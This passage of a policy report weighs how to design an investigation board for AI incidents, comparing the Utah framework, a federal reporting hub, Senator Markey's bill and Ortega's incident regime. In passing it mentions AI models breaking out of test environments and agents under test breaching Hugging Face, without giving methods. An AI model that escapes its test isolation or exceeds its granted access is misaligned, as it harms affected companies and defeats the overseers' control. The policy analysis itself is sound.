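The federal testing framework is voluntary, but the government has already used compulsion alongside it. The June order called for officials to have access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both events. The government can evidently act quickly against a model it considers dangerous, even without an AI statute.

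That power could make an investigator's work harder, because a developer that expects to lose a product over a frank report will write a less frank one. The framework's secrecy is another difficulty, because a board could not show the public that its advice had improved tests whose content was secret. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

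### Can an investigation keep up with the models?

A CSB inquiry usually takes six to 18 months, and the one at Texas City took two years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a board might publish its findings about a model after the developer had retired it. Representative Eric Burlison raised a similar objection to regulation at the December hearing, saying that a rule can take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology "will probably look entirely different".

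This matters less if the board investigates causes that outlast the model. BP's refinery released emergency discharges through an open stack for decades, under two owners and many managers. An AI company can likewise keep the same practices for isolating tests, keeping logs or deciding when to release a model through several generations of models. Advice on those practices would still be useful after a year, unlike advice on the wording of one model's instructions.

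The CSB's interim recommendations are only a partial answer. The board issued the first ones 147 days after the Texas City explosion and 134 days after the Clairton explosion. In that time, an AI developer could have released a successor model with the same fault.

An AI board should be able to work faster, because its investigators can copy logs and replay events without waiting for a laboratory to test broken metal. METR spent six days on site at OpenAI. For an incident with good records, a board could probably give interim advice within a month of getting access, though it would take longer if it had to go to court for that access.

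A board that issues recommendations quickly risks error. Anthropic, for example, later withdrew much of its first explanation of its models' break-ins. A board that had relied on that explanation would have told developers to check that their test environments were properly isolated, which would have been incomplete but still sound advice. Interim recommendations should be limited to measures like this one, which are worth taking whichever explanation turns out to be right. The CSB's early advice to move trailers away from refinery units met the same standard.

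### What people have proposed

Four proposals illustrate the design choices. In March 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, published a framework by its fellow Michelle Sipics for investigating harm from generative AI in Utah. The framework is for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test new AI products under agreed conditions and close oversight. Government officials, developers and industry experts would investigate root causes together, and companies in the scheme would pledge to publish the findings.

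In *Message Incoming*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose that Congress set up a national hub for voluntary, confidential reports. The standards institute NIST would probably run it. Companies that shared their incidents would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's, and employees who reported a threat would be protected from retaliation. The hub's staff could follow up on credible reports, but its main purpose would be to collect and analyse reports.

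Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 comes closest to a CSB for AI. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with subpoena power and technical staff. The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, and at most three could come from one party. The board would not assign fault, and it could examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) goes further by proposing that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model. This would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency could investigate the cause and order all relevant developers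 to improve their security.

| | Utah framework | Federation's hub | Markey's board | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Direct harm from generative AI | Harms and hazards of all kinds | AI-led hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure | National security threats from released models |
| How it gets evidence | Cooperation from companies in the state's scheme | Voluntary reports | Subpoenas | Legal right of access |
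| Can it order changes? | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the four would clearly have investigated the Hugging Face breach. Ortega's regime covers models that the public can already use, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing, though the paper says developers could also write security cases for internal use. Markey's board might have had to argue that a company hosting AI models is critical infrastructure, much as the CSB had to argue that a drilling rig was stationary. The Utah framework would apply only if the company had joined the state's scheme. The hub could have received a report but was not designed to run a full inquiry.

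In its September brief, GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that governments require independent investigations of the most serious ones.

The paper acknowledges another weakness in Ortega's definition. If every claim in a security case can produce a reportable incident, a developer has a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would work, but it would turn an incident investigator into something close to a licensing authority.

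Congress has several other bills to consider besides the bipartisan review-board bill that DiMolfetta describes. The FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents, and the larger ones to undergo annual independent audits. In September, senators including Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

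### Would they avoid the CSB's weaknesses?

#### Evidence

Markey's board could issue subpoenas, but a challenge like Transocean's could delay them for years. The law would therefore need to require developers to preserve records before any dispute begins. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must keep and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require developers to preserve records that investigators need, according to the trade site CFO Dive.

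Utah has a different kind of leverage. Companies join its scheme to get relief from state rules, and their agreements already include safeguards and reporting requirements, as ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* explains. The state could make full cooperation with an investigation a condition of that relief. This would avoid disputes over subpoenas, but a company that expected trouble could decline to join.

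#### A duty to respond

A company can ignore the CSB's recommendations indefinitely, and even the EPA and OSHA have 180 days to answer, which is long enough for an AI developer to replace the model in question. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with follow-up to make sure they do it. A board could get much of that benefit from a simpler rule requiring each recipient of a recommendation to publish a reply within 30 days, stating what it will do, by when, and why it is refusing anything. This would put every recipient under the kind of pressure that seems to have moved Didion, and the board would not get to choose whom to embarrass.

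#### Money

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The CSB's $14.4 million budget falls within that range, although the hub would do far less investigating. The estimate is rough because both ends come from the budgets of other federal programmes, not from a plan for staff and computing. An AI board would have to compete with developers for engineers, so the upper end seems more likely.

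A levy on the largest developers could make the funding steadier. If the roughly five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier split a $20 million budget, each would pay about $4 million, less than 0.1% of the tier's $5 billion revenue threshold. Congress would have to set the levy's rate in law and let the board spend the money without a yearly vote. Otherwise the board could still run out of money in a shutdown, and companies could threaten to lobby for a lower rate whenever they disliked a report.

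#### Filled seats

Markey's bill would create a board of five presidential appointees who need Senate approval, the same structure that has left the CSB short of members. A limit on members from one party protects against partisanship but does not prevent vacancies. A bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) would instead place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The head of NIST, the Commerce secretary and the head of CISA would each choose members. Those officials could fill a vacancy in days, but they could presumably also choose people who would not criticise their agencies. That is a serious drawback if the board is investigating the government's own use of AI.

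The federation's hub avoids the problem because it has staff but no board. A CSB-style body could partly copy this by letting its chief investigator open cases and publish interim advice, and requiring board votes only for final reports. If a clause also kept members in office until their successors arrived, vacancies would do much less damage.

#### Secrets

An investigator of AI incidents would handle valuable trade secrets and details of attacks that others could copy. The federation's proposal would restrict sensitive technical specifications to government agencies and let people who report an incident hide their names from everyone but the hub's staff. Ortega wants investigators to have extensive access to test the model and some access to its inner workings. A board could examine the model on the developer's premises, as METR did with OpenAI's records, and take away only its notes and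 the extracts it needed. This would reduce the harm if the board's security were as weak as the CSB's.

The opposite danger is that investigators publish too little. Even in aviation, the usual model for openness, safety advocates complain that national agencies have not published enough accident reports to produce useful recommendations (Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, 2026). An AI board's founding law should therefore set a deadline for a public report. The board could remove dangerous details, but it should state what kind of information it removed and why. The company under investigation should be able to object to publication but not veto it.

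#### Conflicts of interest

Most people who understand leading AI models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them, so it would be hard to find independent investigators. The Washington Times (2024) noted the same difficulty with the cyber board, since security experts move between government and industry, and the government relies on products and services it buys from the top security firms. Full-time investigators who hold no shares in AI developers would be better than volunteers like the cyber board's. Markey's bill provides for engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts on staff.

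The Utah framework does less to prevent conflicts of interest, because developers would help investigate incidents involving their own products. They know things the state's officials don't, so excluding them entirely would be foolish. The NTSB lets an aircraft's manufacturer help gather the facts of a crash but not take part in the analysis, which is a workable compromise. Utah's AI office also has a conflict of interest, because it would investigate failures in a scheme it runs and promotes.

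Washington may have a similar problem. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing how developers report incidents to federal officials. The military worries about AI but also uses it, and could be reluctant to publicise a fault in a system it depended on.

### Should the investigator be able to give orders?

Giving an investigator binding power makes most sense if nobody else can act on its findings. In the aviation model that reformers admire, the NTSB explains a crash and the FAA can then change the rules. Ortega notes that after a Colgan Air crash in 2009, the FAA raised the minimum flight time for co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500. Copying only the NTSB for AI would leave out the regulator that made airlines comply. Even with regulators, though, the chemical industry still has no general dust standard, which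 the CSB first asked for in 2006.

Competition strengthens the argument for binding orders. If a board found that developers needed to slow their training runs to monitor agents properly, each of the five largest companies might agree and still refuse, because any one that complied could fall behind. An order to all five would remove that fear. Ortega adds that the worst AI incidents could kill thousands of people within months, which makes it hard to defend a system that relies on voluntary compliance by every company.

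There are also strong reasons to keep investigation separate from enforcement. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to someone who can order the company to stop selling its product. An investigator that gives orders also has a stake in those orders being right. If a second incident happened because an order was mistaken or too weak, the agency would have to investigate itself.

Ortega presents the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which both investigates and regulates, as a model, and says it put resident inspectors in every nuclear plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But President Carter also appointed an outside commission to investigate that accident, and it criticised both the NRC and the plant's operator. The NRC might have found the same faults in its own work, but the public had more reason to believe an outsider.

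Orders also need stronger evidence than advice does. The CSB can recommend a measure based on a "likely" sequence of events, and a company that knows better can propose an alternative. A mistaken order would impose the wrong remedy on the whole industry, and companies could challenge it in court. Binding rules can also be slow. Ortega says the NRC issued new fire safety rules in 1980, five years after the Browns Ferry plant fire that prompted them. The FAA took four years to act on the Colgan crash.

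On balance, the case for separating investigation from enforcement is stronger, provided a regulator exists to receive the findings. The board would need binding power to make a developer preserve a model, open its logs and answer recommendations in public, but it would not need power over how the developer builds its products.

Emergencies call for a different authority, because an investigation is too slow to stop a model that is already doing harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to suspend or slow a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Because the investigator would not have given the order, it could credibly examine the decision to stop the model as well as the incident.

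Lasting rules would have to come from a regulator that does not yet exist at federal level. Johnson reports that the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November 2026, would add civil penalties for companies that broke its safety requirements, but lawmakers have only begun to prepare it. For now, the nearest substitute is a state with the power to hold a developer to its published safety framework. Congress could remove that power, since the FRONTIER Act would apparently let states regulate how companies use AI but not how they develop it. If it does so without giving a federal agency the same authority, an AI board would have to rely on persuasion alone.
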